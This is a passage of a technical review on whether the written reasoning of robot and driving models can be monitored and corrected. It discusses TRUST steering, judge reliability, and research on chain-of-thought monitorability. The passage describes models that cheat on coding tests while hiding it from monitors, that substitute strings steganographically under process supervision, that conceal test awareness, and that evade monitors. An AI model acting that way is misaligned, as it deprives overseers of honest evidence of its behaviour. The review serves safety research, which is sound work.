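TRUST can also correct a doubtful trace while the robot model is writing it. At each step, the robot model gives every possible next token a probability, π(w). When V is below δ, TRUST takes the ten most probable tokens, tries adding each to the trace, and estimates V for each result. It then picks the next token at random with these adjusted probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \pi(w)\, e^{\beta g(w)}, \qquad g(w) = \ln\frac{V_w}{1 - V_w}$$

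Here V_w is the estimate after adding token w, and β sets the strength of the steering. (The published formula also subtracts the average of g over the ten tokens, which doesn't affect the probabilities once they are rescaled to sum to one.) Karnik and colleagues used β = 15 for driving and β = 10 for the arm. With β = 15, a token that brings V to 55% gets about twenty times the boost of one that brings it to 50%. The robot model still supplies the ten candidates, but TRUST strongly influences which one the model writes. Once V rises above δ again, the robot model chooses its own tokens again.

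A simpler method is best-of-N, in which the robot model writes N complete traces and acts on the one with the highest V. Karnik and colleagues used N = 4 for the car and N = 32 for the arm, so that both methods took about the same time. The table gives the share of traces or claims that the judge called correct.

| | No correction | Best-of-N | TRUST steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving traces | 75.9% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
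| Arm: what the gripper is holding | 69.3% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
| Arm: which action to take | 68.8% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| Arm: where things are | 82.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| Arm: which object is which | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |

Steering corrected 76.1% of the incorrect driving traces, compared with 46.0% for best-of-4. Best-of-N can't produce a correct trace if the robot model never writes one. In one scene, all six of Alpamayo 1.5's unsteered traces were wrong, while all six steered traces were correct. The unsteered trace that Karnik and colleagues print describes the car nudging left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist, with a stop sign ahead.

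Steering also spoiled 5.6% of the driving traces that had been correct, whereas best-of-4 spoiled 1.4%. Because most traces were correct to begin with, even a small rate adds many errors. Of every 1,000 driving traces, steering would fix about 183 and spoil about 43. That would leave 100 incorrect, more than 40% of them because of steering.

Those errors may also be hard for TRUST to catch, because the steering favoured their words for raising TRUST's score. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. TRUST was trained on traces that the robot model wrote without steering, so strong steering can produce text unlike anything in the training data, or text that exploits TRUST's mistakes. A second monitor not used for steering would be a better check on the final trace.

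More accurate written reasoning also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. With TRUST's corrections, the car had fewer collisions in difficult scenes, but the robot arm completed about as many tasks as before.

### How much depends on the judge

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the judge, Claude Opus 5, and TRUST learned from labels made to the same standard. If the judge regularly mistakes a van in the next lane for one directly ahead, TRUST can learn that mistake and be scored as correct when it repeats it.

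Karnik and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the traces from 100 randomly chosen driving scenes. By this model's judgments, steering raised the share of correct traces from 67.8% to 79.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge. But TRUST detected only 71.2% of the errors, about 15 percentage points less than before. This lower figure is probably the better guide to how well TRUST would do against a standard it wasn't trained to imitate.

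The labels are likely to be weakest on lane assignment. The judge's instructions include the warning that "Lane assignment is where judges most often go wrong", and both of the corrected driving traces that Karnik and colleagues illustrate involved it. The judge also had only images from a single instant, which rarely show whether another car is merging or cutting in. It was supposed to mark such claims unclear unless the images made the answer clear. Unclear traces were left out of both training and testing, although TRUST would have to score them on the road.

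The rule for the arm was more lenient. The judge assessed four kinds of claim. A trace counted as correct if at least one claim was true and none was false, so it could pass with three claims that nobody could verify.

People find this kind of judgement difficult too. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), four people checked 100 driving traces for five kinds of consistency. They agreed least about whether the description of the scene matched the camera image, with an average kappa of 0.475, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the majority on 78 of the 90 traces that had one, with a kappa of 0.683, so it did about as well as another person might.

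If Claude Opus 5 matched people 87% of the time, as Gemini did, and TRUST's disagreements with the judge were independent of the judge's mistakes, TRUST would match people on about 79% of driving traces instead of 89%. The two studies used different traces and standards, so the exact figure means little. But a monitor that learns from an imperfect judge will usually be less accurate than its agreement with that judge suggests.

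Foutter and colleagues had this problem when they trained their own checker, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87 overall but 0.81 at judging whether the description matched the image. They then used Pinocchio's scores as a reward to train a driving model to write more consistent traces. On held-out drives in Germany, Gemini judged 69.2% of the resulting scene descriptions to be accurate, up from 48.0%. With a reward from a general-purpose judge model that compared the reasoning with expert reasoning, the figure was 76.9%. Foutter and colleagues suggest that Pinocchio's weakness at checking descriptions against images carried over into the driving model.

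TRUST's training data also has a problem that a better judge wouldn't solve. Karnik and colleagues kept only scenes where the six traces contradicted one another. If Alpamayo 1.5 misread an unusual road sign the same way every time, that scene would never enter the data. TRUST might still catch the error, since it interprets the images itself, but it wouldn't have been trained on mistakes that the robot model makes consistently, which are also the ones best-of-N can't fix.

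### Incorrect traces and unsafe ones

Human labels give a clearer idea of what a scene check could achieve. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator AlpaSim. They called a trace reliable if the images supported its claims about the scene, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasoning made sense. The annotators judged this without looking at the car's planned path. One person labelled most of the traces, and a second agreed on nine of the ten that both labelled.

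Of the 150 traces, 50 were unreliable. Of those 50, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, but only seven prescribed an unsafe manoeuvre. For example, a trace might wrongly place a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane when it is in the next lane, so the car leaves a gap it doesn't need.

Yu and colleagues also labelled the planned paths as safe or unsafe. Nine of the 100 reliable traces and eight of the 50 unreliable ones came with an unsafe path. A perfect detector of unreliable traces would therefore have caught only eight of the 17 unsafe paths, while also flagging 42 traces whose paths were safe. Unsafe paths were more common among the unreliable traces (16% against 9%), but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

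So TRUST's detection rate of 86.4% doesn't measure the share of dangerous situations it would catch. A trace can count as incorrect because of a false claim or unsuitable behaviour, and neither is always dangerous. Accelerating towards a junction and leaving too large a gap can each count as one incorrect trace. To measure safety directly, researchers would have to label which errors could cause harm and report the detection rate for those alone.

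Reliability also varied by manoeuvre. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 61 of 75 traces about keeping to a lane were reliable, as were 40 of 52 about following another car, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and three of eight about yielding. Alpamayo 1.5 was least reliable when it had to tell lanes apart or judge whether there was a gap, and mistakes about these can put the car in another vehicle's path. A scene check could do well on average by handling routine driving and still be poor at lane changes.

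Yu and colleagues picked their traces to cover many situations, so the one-third figure does not estimate how often the model goes wrong in ordinary traffic. The model's successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, may also make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues recommend screening the reasoning for reliability while the car is driving, which TRUST attempts to do. Running TRUST on traces that people have labelled would be more informative than adding a third judge model.

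### Noticing what matters

A trace can also describe a scene accurately but give the wrong reason for an action. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can tell which things in a scene affect the car. In one example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder. The light is active because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is dormant because they have no effect now but clearly would if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor.

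These terms have exact definitions. Let S be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, G the actual scene, and G⁻ˣ the same scene with object X absent for the preceding two seconds. Then

$$X \text{ is active} \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

An object is dormant if it is not active but could become so within half a second through one realistic action of its own. Anything else in view is a distractor.

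The labels rest on judgement, because nobody can replay a recorded drive without a pedestrian to see what would change. Claude Opus 4.6 drew a graph of causes for each scene. People reviewed all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46% of them, most often because the model had listed something irrelevant as a cause. This is a reason to be cautious about using any model to judge whether a driving trace makes sense. The finished questions seem sound, since an independent check of 365 found three wrong answers.

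Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions to 13 models. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, and only 16.7% when the question wrongly attributed the car's behaviour to a noticeable but irrelevant object.

Ignorance alone can't explain a score so far below guessing. Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it, and they found that some scores mostly reflected a habit of answering "no". Alpamayo 1.5 got 66.4% on one type of question where "no" was often correct, while Cosmos-Reason-2 got 28.9%. The test also measures how a model answers questions, not what it writes while driving.

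The comparison between the two models is still worrying. Chembu and colleagues treat Cosmos-Reason-2 as the model from which Alpamayo 1.5 was built, and on that basis, Alpamayo scored 33.7 percentage points lower after being trained to drive. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only 2.3 points below its own starting model. They suspect that Alpamayo's larger drop came from rewarding it for agreement between its reasoning and its trajectory, because that reward may favour explanations that fit ordinary driving. They base this on three models and did not retrain any of them to test it.

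Driving models in general also seemed to treat distractors as causes too often. On average, they scored 6.8 percentage points higher on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors. The three general-purpose models scored 6.5 points higher on the distractor questions.

TRUST's definition of a correct trace doesn't fully cover traces that give the wrong reason for a sensible action. For example, a car might write "slow down for the parked car" when the real reason to slow down is a pedestrian at the kerb. There is a parked car, and slowing down is sensible, so a judge following Karnik and colleagues' instructions could reasonably label the trace correct. The mistake would matter if the car then passed the parked vehicle and sped up while the pedestrian was still waiting to cross.

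## Whether a harmful aim would show in the text

A trace may give the wrong reason for an action by mistake, but it could also leave out a reason the user would object to. Suppose engineers rewarded a household robot whenever a camera detected no broken dishes on the counter, and the robot learned to hide the pieces. Any sensible plan screen would flag "put the broken cup behind the toaster, out of view", but it would have nothing to flag if the model wrote "tidy the counter" and made the same movements.

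Almost all the evidence on whether models write down harmful aims comes from text-only reasoning models, which answer questions or write code after producing a trace. Papers on these models usually call the trace a chain of thought, or CoT. They also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects what actually produces the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. A trace could leave out most of the model's reasons and still mention hiding the cup, which is all the monitor needs.

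### The argument from necessity

The main reason to think a harmful aim would show in the text is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing things down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

Nearly all current language models produce each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use the numbers computed for earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can return to the bottom of the stack only as a written token, which the model then reads like any other. A model can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last before it has to write something. Any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

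If a harmful act takes that much reasoning, at least some of it must appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read it, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the usual way. They also give a weaker reason for optimism, which is that models often write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Misbehaving models have written things as blunt as "Let's sabotage". But further training could change this habit.

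Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that monitoring is more reliable when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a task. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) summarise their argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Earlier studies had found monitoring failures on tasks that the model could do without written reasoning, so the text could simply justify an answer the model had already computed. When the written reasoning was necessary, Emmons and colleagues found that monitoring worked perfectly or almost perfectly.

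Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows only that some reasoning must appear in the text, and that the incriminating part might still be missing. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

### Influences that the model doesn't mention

Researchers usually look for missing reasons by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Bürger and colleagues also found models using hints without mentioning them, and they cite Chen and colleagues among several groups with the same result.

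Defenders of monitoring reasonably reply that copying a hint is easy. Qwen3-8B, the main model that Bürger and colleagues tested, picked the hinted answer much more often when it answered without a reasoning trace. Hint studies therefore show that models don't always report influences they can follow without reasoning, but provide little evidence about hard tasks.

So Bürger and colleagues looked for missing reasons on tasks that the model couldn't do without a trace. In their clearest example, Qwen3-8B had to diagnose a patient with one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts, such as age, sex and laboratory results. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. They then sampled large numbers of traces with and without a particular fact in the prompt. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ is the share without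 it, then

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

is an estimate of the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, R is 20%. A monitorable model should then give the patient's sex as a reason in at least 20% of its correct responses.

Qwen3-8B fell far short of this. R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", yet the model almost never gave either as a reason.

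The patient's sex and the thyroxine field seem to have influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote in its trace, but a person reading the trace wouldn't have known about that influence. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead used the trace only to work through the laboratory results and considered the other fact separately at the end. They took traces that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt afterwards, and made the model answer as soon as its reasoning had settled on a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

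This is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument, but a harmful plan is different from a bias. Bürger and colleagues distinguish influences that nudge a model's reasoning about something else from those that need extended reasoning of their own. They expect monitoring to work when that reasoning is long enough, and they think Emmons and colleagues' successful tests were very likely of this type. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where cues that mainly affected the final answer were harder to monitor than conditions that shaped the reasoning. If a robot had to work out in words how to hide a broken cup from everyone in the house, the scheme would probably show in its trace, but a slight tendency to leave cups near the edge of the table might not show.

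The monitor also has to interpret the text correctly. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security, and the correct answer. The panel labeled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by one model, the panel's labels matched human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the panel unanimously approved a confident explanation of a bug that couldn't occur.

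In a separate study of hints, Li and colleagues' monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did too, so the trace may have added nothing. Any test of a trace monitor should therefore include a second monitor that is given only the behaviour, which for a robot would be its motion.

### Shorter traces in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how well a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performs when it sees only the reasoning trace, only the actions and answers, or everything. The monitored model is one that Zhu and colleagues used to plan robot actions in their LEASH experiments. In some tests, OpenAI adds a hint or makes another change to the prompt, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor judges which steps the model took, or whether the result has a certain property,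 such as a coding solution that cheats. The monitor's score takes into account both the misbehaviour it catches and the innocent cases it correctly clears.

Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so reading traces is still worthwhile. But GPT-6 Astra's traces were less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and the monitor that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. Among long traces of similar length, most of the difference disappeared.

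The gap remained on some tests. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reason the model gave appeared unrelated to the change. This resembles what Bürger and colleagues found in much smaller models. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve properly, Astra often described its workaround as normal modular design, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

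Astra can also do far more without a trace than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete without one may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a task that required written steps from one model may not require them from its successor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for methods to establish that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its trace. Developers would have to apply these methods again to every new model.

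There is also more direct evidence that models leave things out of their written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article about Anthropic's findings, reports that researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to study Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, the tools indicated that the model suspected a test, although its trace didn't mention this. Suspecting a test isn't a harmful aim, but an overseer would want to know about it.

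### How training can teach a model to leave things out

Developers who see a model writing about cheating might penalise it for doing so. Whether this works depends on which behaviour then earns the highest reward. In an invented example, a coding model solves problems properly 40% of the time but can always pass the tests by cheating. The table shows its average reward with and without a grader that reads the trace and cancels the reward if it mentions cheating.

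| What the model does | Trace not graded | Trace graded |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem properly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes about something else | 1 | 1 |

The model gains nothing by leaving cheating out of its trace unless a grader penalizes traces that show it. With such a grader, silent cheating gets the most reward, so training strengthens it. The developers wanted proper solutions, but the grader doesn't make those any more rewarding. The traces look better, but they no longer give a monitor evidence of the cheating.

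If the model needs the text to cheat, it may express the same reasoning in different words. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models penalised for using particular strings substituted others and kept solving the task the same way.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible coding tests while avoiding detection by a monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. The model often described a general solution in its written reasoning and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. The researchers then tried to repair the model.

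Their repair rewards traces for being informative about what follows. Let x be the prompt, r the trace, y the program that the model writes after it, and r₁ to rₙ the traces that the model wrote in n attempts at the same prompt. Apart from an adjustment for the program's length, the reward is

$$\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, r_k)\right)$$

The reward is high when the program is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. A vague promise of a general solution gets a low reward, because many different programs could follow it. Anwar and colleagues focused the training on the least informative traces. They also limited how much the model could change what it does after a given trace, which makes it less likely to develop a private code in its traces.

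After the repair, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems. The monitor caught only 37.4% of that cheating, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of problems to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. Rewarding longer traces instead raised the detection rate only to 3.9%, so the extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

Rewarding a model for brevity can also make its reasoning harder to monitor, even if nobody is trying to clean up the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of a reasoning trace: legibility (whether a reader can understand it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Anwar and colleagues combined the two into a score from 0 to 4. After they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, its average score on difficult science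 questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Robot developers also have a reason to want short traces, since the robot may have to wait for the model to finish writing.

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, but it has done so by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that this had happened for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and reported no clear loss of monitorability. The AI safety group Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but pointed out that an average score could miss a rare and important loss. If a model mentioned wanting power in one trace out of a thousand, and the grader marked those traces down, training could remove the mentions without affecting the average. Redwood put the chance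 that the accident had suppressed something of this sort at roughly 3%. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar mistake at Anthropic, which affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research thinks two less direct effects may matter more than these accidents. First, rewarding a model for good-looking answers can also change its traces, because the same network writes both. Second, a model that learns from an earlier model's output may pick up that model's omissions. Most reasoning VLAs learn to write their traces from another model's text.

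### What carries over to robots

Much of the harm a robot arm could do takes very little reasoning. It could knock a glass off a counter or swing a hot pan into someone in a second or two. Plain VLAs already control an arm without writing anything, so the argument from necessity is no reason to expect such harm to appear in a trace. At best, a monitor would rely on the model's habit of describing what it is about to do.

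A robot can also use its surroundings as memory, unlike a model answering a question in text. Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on the text being the only way to carry an intermediate result forward. But after each action chunk, the robot takes a new picture, which shows whatever it has just moved. Once the broken cup is beside the toaster, the model can react to the picture and push the cup behind the toaster without a written reminder. In principle, a robot could carry out quite a long harmful sequence this way, as a series of reactions that are each too simple to need text.

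A harmful aim couldn't bypass the reasoning trace if the model chose its motion from the trace alone. Foutter and colleagues define the strongest form of faithfulness as, roughly, the camera image affecting the action only through the trace. An aim prompted by something in the image would then have to change the text before it could change the motion. But Bürger and colleagues' patients show that an influence can pass through text without the model naming it. Reasoning VLAs generally don't meet the definition anyway, because they use the image and the instruction again when they choose the motion.

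The argument from necessity is stronger for long tasks that a robot has to plan in advance. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) describes a robot model that writes a complete plan from the first camera image, with a predicted picture for each stage, and uses it for the rest of the task. Trinh and colleagues found that corrupting DeepThinkVLA's trace did the most damage where the words alone determined the goal. In a system like Gemini Robotics 1.5, the action model gets its task from the planner's sentences, so a harmful plan with many steps would have to pass through them.

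The planner's text has to include the steps but not the reasons for them. A planner could tell the action model to put the cup behind the toaster without giving a reason, and the instruction would look like part of tidying up. The reason is more likely to appear in what the planner wrote before listing the steps, so a monitor should read that too.

Planners are often general-purpose language models, so the evidence from text-only models applies to them almost directly. If GPT-6 Astra writes short or empty traces when it plans for a kitchen robot, the robot's monitor has little or nothing to read, which is the same problem OpenAI's monitor has. The robot's operator may also have less to read than OpenAI does. Li and colleagues note that a company may release a summary instead of the original trace, and that summarising can remove hesitation and changes of mind or make the reasoning look more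 coherent than it was.

The way VLAs learn to write is probably a bigger obstacle. Korbak and colleagues are hopeful about reasoning models whose traces developers don't directly supervise, because those traces can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. DeepThinkVLA instead learned to write its traces by imitating annotations. Presumably none of them disclosed a harmful aim, so if the model acquired one later, it would have no example of writing about it. Its reinforcement learning didn't grade the content of the traces, so they could become more revealing, but it isn't clear why they would.

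Some developers of driving models deliberately grade or reward the model's reasoning during training, which OpenAI tries to avoid. NVIDIA graded the quality of Alpamayo-R1's reasoning, and Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for traces that their checker approved. A model that had learned to cut in front of other vehicles could easily get a good grade by writing what a careful driver would write. NVIDIA's separate reward for agreement between the reasoning and the planned path should discourage this, much as Anwar and colleagues' reward does, because the careful reasoning wouldn't match the path. It is an open question whether that effect is stronger than the pressure to write reasoning that gets a good grade.

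Robots with concealed aims are still hypothetical. A literature search found no study of one, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots built on large models, states that systematic studies of misalignment in such robots "remain underexplored". The documented failures mostly have simpler causes. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026), for example, examines commercial robots that make movements nobody asked for. Sometimes the large model mistakes a harmless remark for a command. In other cases it understands the user correctly, but the smaller model that turns its output into motion interprets that output differently. A monitor reading the large model's text could catch the first kind of error but would find nothing wrong in the second.

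*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes a failure that would be even harder to notice, in which the robot does the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Neither the text nor the motion would look wrong until the situation changed.

Researchers could start to test for concealed aims without building a dangerous robot. They could reward a simulated arm for a side effect that is not in its instructions, such as nudging a particular cup towards the edge of the table, and count how often the cup appears in its written reasoning. They could then compare a monitor that reads this reasoning with one that sees only the motion. Repeating the experiment with a side effect that takes many planned steps would show whether the need to write out a plan helps in monitoring robots as much as it seems to with text-only models.

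## Whether the written reasoning steers the motion

When a monitor finds a mistake in a trace, it can withhold the motion or correct the text. Correcting the text only helps if the robot then moves differently, and Karnik and colleagues give an example of each outcome. When they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's sentence about the green light with one about stopping for the yellow arrow, the car's planned path changed to slow down for the stop line. The average distance between the best of six planned paths and the recorded driver's path fell from 8.8 metres to 2.0 metres. They also corrected DeepThinkVLA when it wrote that it was grasping a box of cream cheese it had not yet picked up, but the arm's next action chunk hardly changed.

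Karnik and colleagues use "actionability" to mean whether correcting the reasoning trace changes the robot's motion in the intended direction. A monitor that only stops the robot can work with text that predicts the motion without influencing it.

### Overwriting a step of the trace

To find out whether the text causes the motion, researchers change the text, keep everything else the same, and watch what the robot does. Foutter and colleagues turned this into a definition of faithfulness. In their driving model, a trace describes the scene (r₁), gives a reason for the next move (r₂) and names a manoeuvre (r₃), such as keeping to the lane or turning right. If the model is faithful, then for any replacement manoeuvre r₃′,

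$$p(a \mid do(r_3 = r_3'),\, o,\, r_1,\, r_2) = p(a \mid r_3')$$

The notation do(r₃ = r₃′) means an experimenter replaces the manoeuvre the model wrote with r₃′. The left side is the probability of each motion after the replacement, with the camera image and the rest of the trace still in the model's context. The right side depends only on the new manoeuvre. So if the experimenter replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the equation requires the car to turn right, even if the image and the earlier sentences favour going straight.

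The experimenter could also overwrite the reason, r₂. The model then has to write a manoeuvre that follows from the new reason, and the motion may depend only on that manoeuvre:

$$p(a \mid do(r_2 = r_2'),\, o,\, r_1) = \sum_{r_3} p(r_3 \mid r_2')\; p(a \mid r_3)$$

Neither equation includes the camera image on its right side, so the definition is stricter than any robot should meet. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, and a car that planned its path from them alone would probably leave the road. Researchers therefore use a weaker test, in which they replace the text, keep the image, and measure whether the motion shifts toward what the new text describes.

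### Text that agrees with the motion without causing it

Overwriting a trace requires access to the model while it runs. It is easier to check whether a finished trace is consistent, and Foutter and colleagues do this for five pairs: the image and the description, the description and the reason, the reason and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the reason and the path. Let R(u, v) be 1 if v is consistent with u, and 0 otherwise. The trace passes only if all five pairs are consistent:

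$$F = R(o, r_1)\, R(r_1, r_2)\, R(r_2, r_3)\, R(r_3, a)\, R(r_2, a) = 1$$

They prove that a faithful model always passes if whoever judges the pairs makes no mistakes. In a faithful model, each step comes only from the step before it, so the two should be consistent. The reason can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the path should fit the reason as well. On this argument, a single inconsistent trace is enough to show a model isn't faithful.

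The proof assumes that each step follows sensibly from the one before, which the equations don't guarantee. Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 describes a stopped vehicle that isn't there, as it did in one of the scenes that TRUST corrected, and then brakes because of that description. The description doesn't match the image, so F is 0, even though the text controlled the car. A trace can therefore fail because the model misread the scene, even if it acts on every word it writes.

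Passing the consistency check doesn't show that the written reasoning influenced the robot's path. A model could work out the path directly from the image and separately write a description that fits. All five pairs would then be consistent, even though overwriting the written manoeuvre would leave the path unchanged. For this reason, Foutter and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient.

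To test whether better text goes with better driving, an annotator compared 200 pairs of responses from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer text, but it sometimes fell when the older text was better or when neither text matched the scene. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve the driving without improving the text. The comparison is only indirect evidence about whether the text affects the driving, because nobody overwrote any text.

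The same caution applies to the driving model that Foutter and colleagues trained with Pinocchio, their consistency checker. Gemini rated 61.4% of the model's traces fully consistent, compared with 57.5% when the reward came from a general-purpose judge and 43.4% when it was for path accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues describe these differences as improvements in faithfulness of 4% and 18%, but they are percentage-point improvements in consistency, which the model might have achieved just by describing its path better.

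In another test, Foutter and colleagues changed the image instead of the text, using an image generator to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in its planned path in 31.8% of scenes, but in its text in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded appropriately but the text did not. The researchers report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 in how often the text and path responded together, but this is based on only five scenes compared with three.

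In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the text written by ORION, a driving model, agrees with its driving, but the meaning of the text doesn't control the driving. ORION describes the scene, lists important objects and writes a driving instruction before it plans a path. The researchers tested it in CARLA, the driving simulator that also produced its training data. The speed change in ORION's text was compatible with the one it commanded 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard.

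They then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The table shows how the passage and two altered versions of it affected the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds.

| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The braking passage | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
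| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The word "depicts" appears in everything ORION wrote on this route, and repeating it slowed the car about twice as much as the sensible passage did. Of the passages that Nguyen and colleagues wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. If a monitor corrected ORION's driving instruction, there would be no way to predict which way the car would respond. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and driving usually agree because both depend on the same images.

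### A driving model that acts on its text

Alpamayo 1.5 gave nearly the opposite result. Its text and driving often disagreed. When Alpamayo was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane, its text and driving were compatible only 13% of the time, compared with 92% for ORION. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this kind of disagreement to timing, since Alpamayo braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down.

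Alpamayo 1.5 did, however, respond to the meaning of newly inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a stopped car by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes added up when the car drove with the inserted text. After 5.9 seconds of text about a stopped car, it was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 kept stopping for imaginary obstacles and finished none of its four attempts, but it finished all four with the instruction to accelerate.

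The earlier Alpamayo-R1 responded only a third to a fifth as strongly as Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and motion. That may be right, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, and they didn't test the three changes separately.

Incorrect text can also cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It had stopped every time with its own text. The inserted text had no effect when the obstacle was another car filling the lane, presumably because the image was too clear to override. Alpamayo 1.5 learned from real camera footage and probably interprets CARLA's graphics less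 well, so Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence on real roads.

Karnik and colleagues tested whether TRUST's corrections made Alpamayo 1.5 safer over 888 clips in AlpaSim. Their main result is for 300 hard clips, in which the uncorrected car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Corrections reduced the share of these clips with a collision from 15.33% to 10.67%. Over all 888 clips, the fall from 16.22% to 15.32% was small enough to be chance. Converting the percentages to numbers of clips shows where the improvement was:

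| Clips | Collisions with uncorrected text | Collisions with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hard clips | 46 | 32 |
| Other 588 clips | 98 | 104 |
| All 888 clips | 144 | 136 |

The extra six collisions on the easier clips could also be chance, but there is no sign that the corrections helped there.

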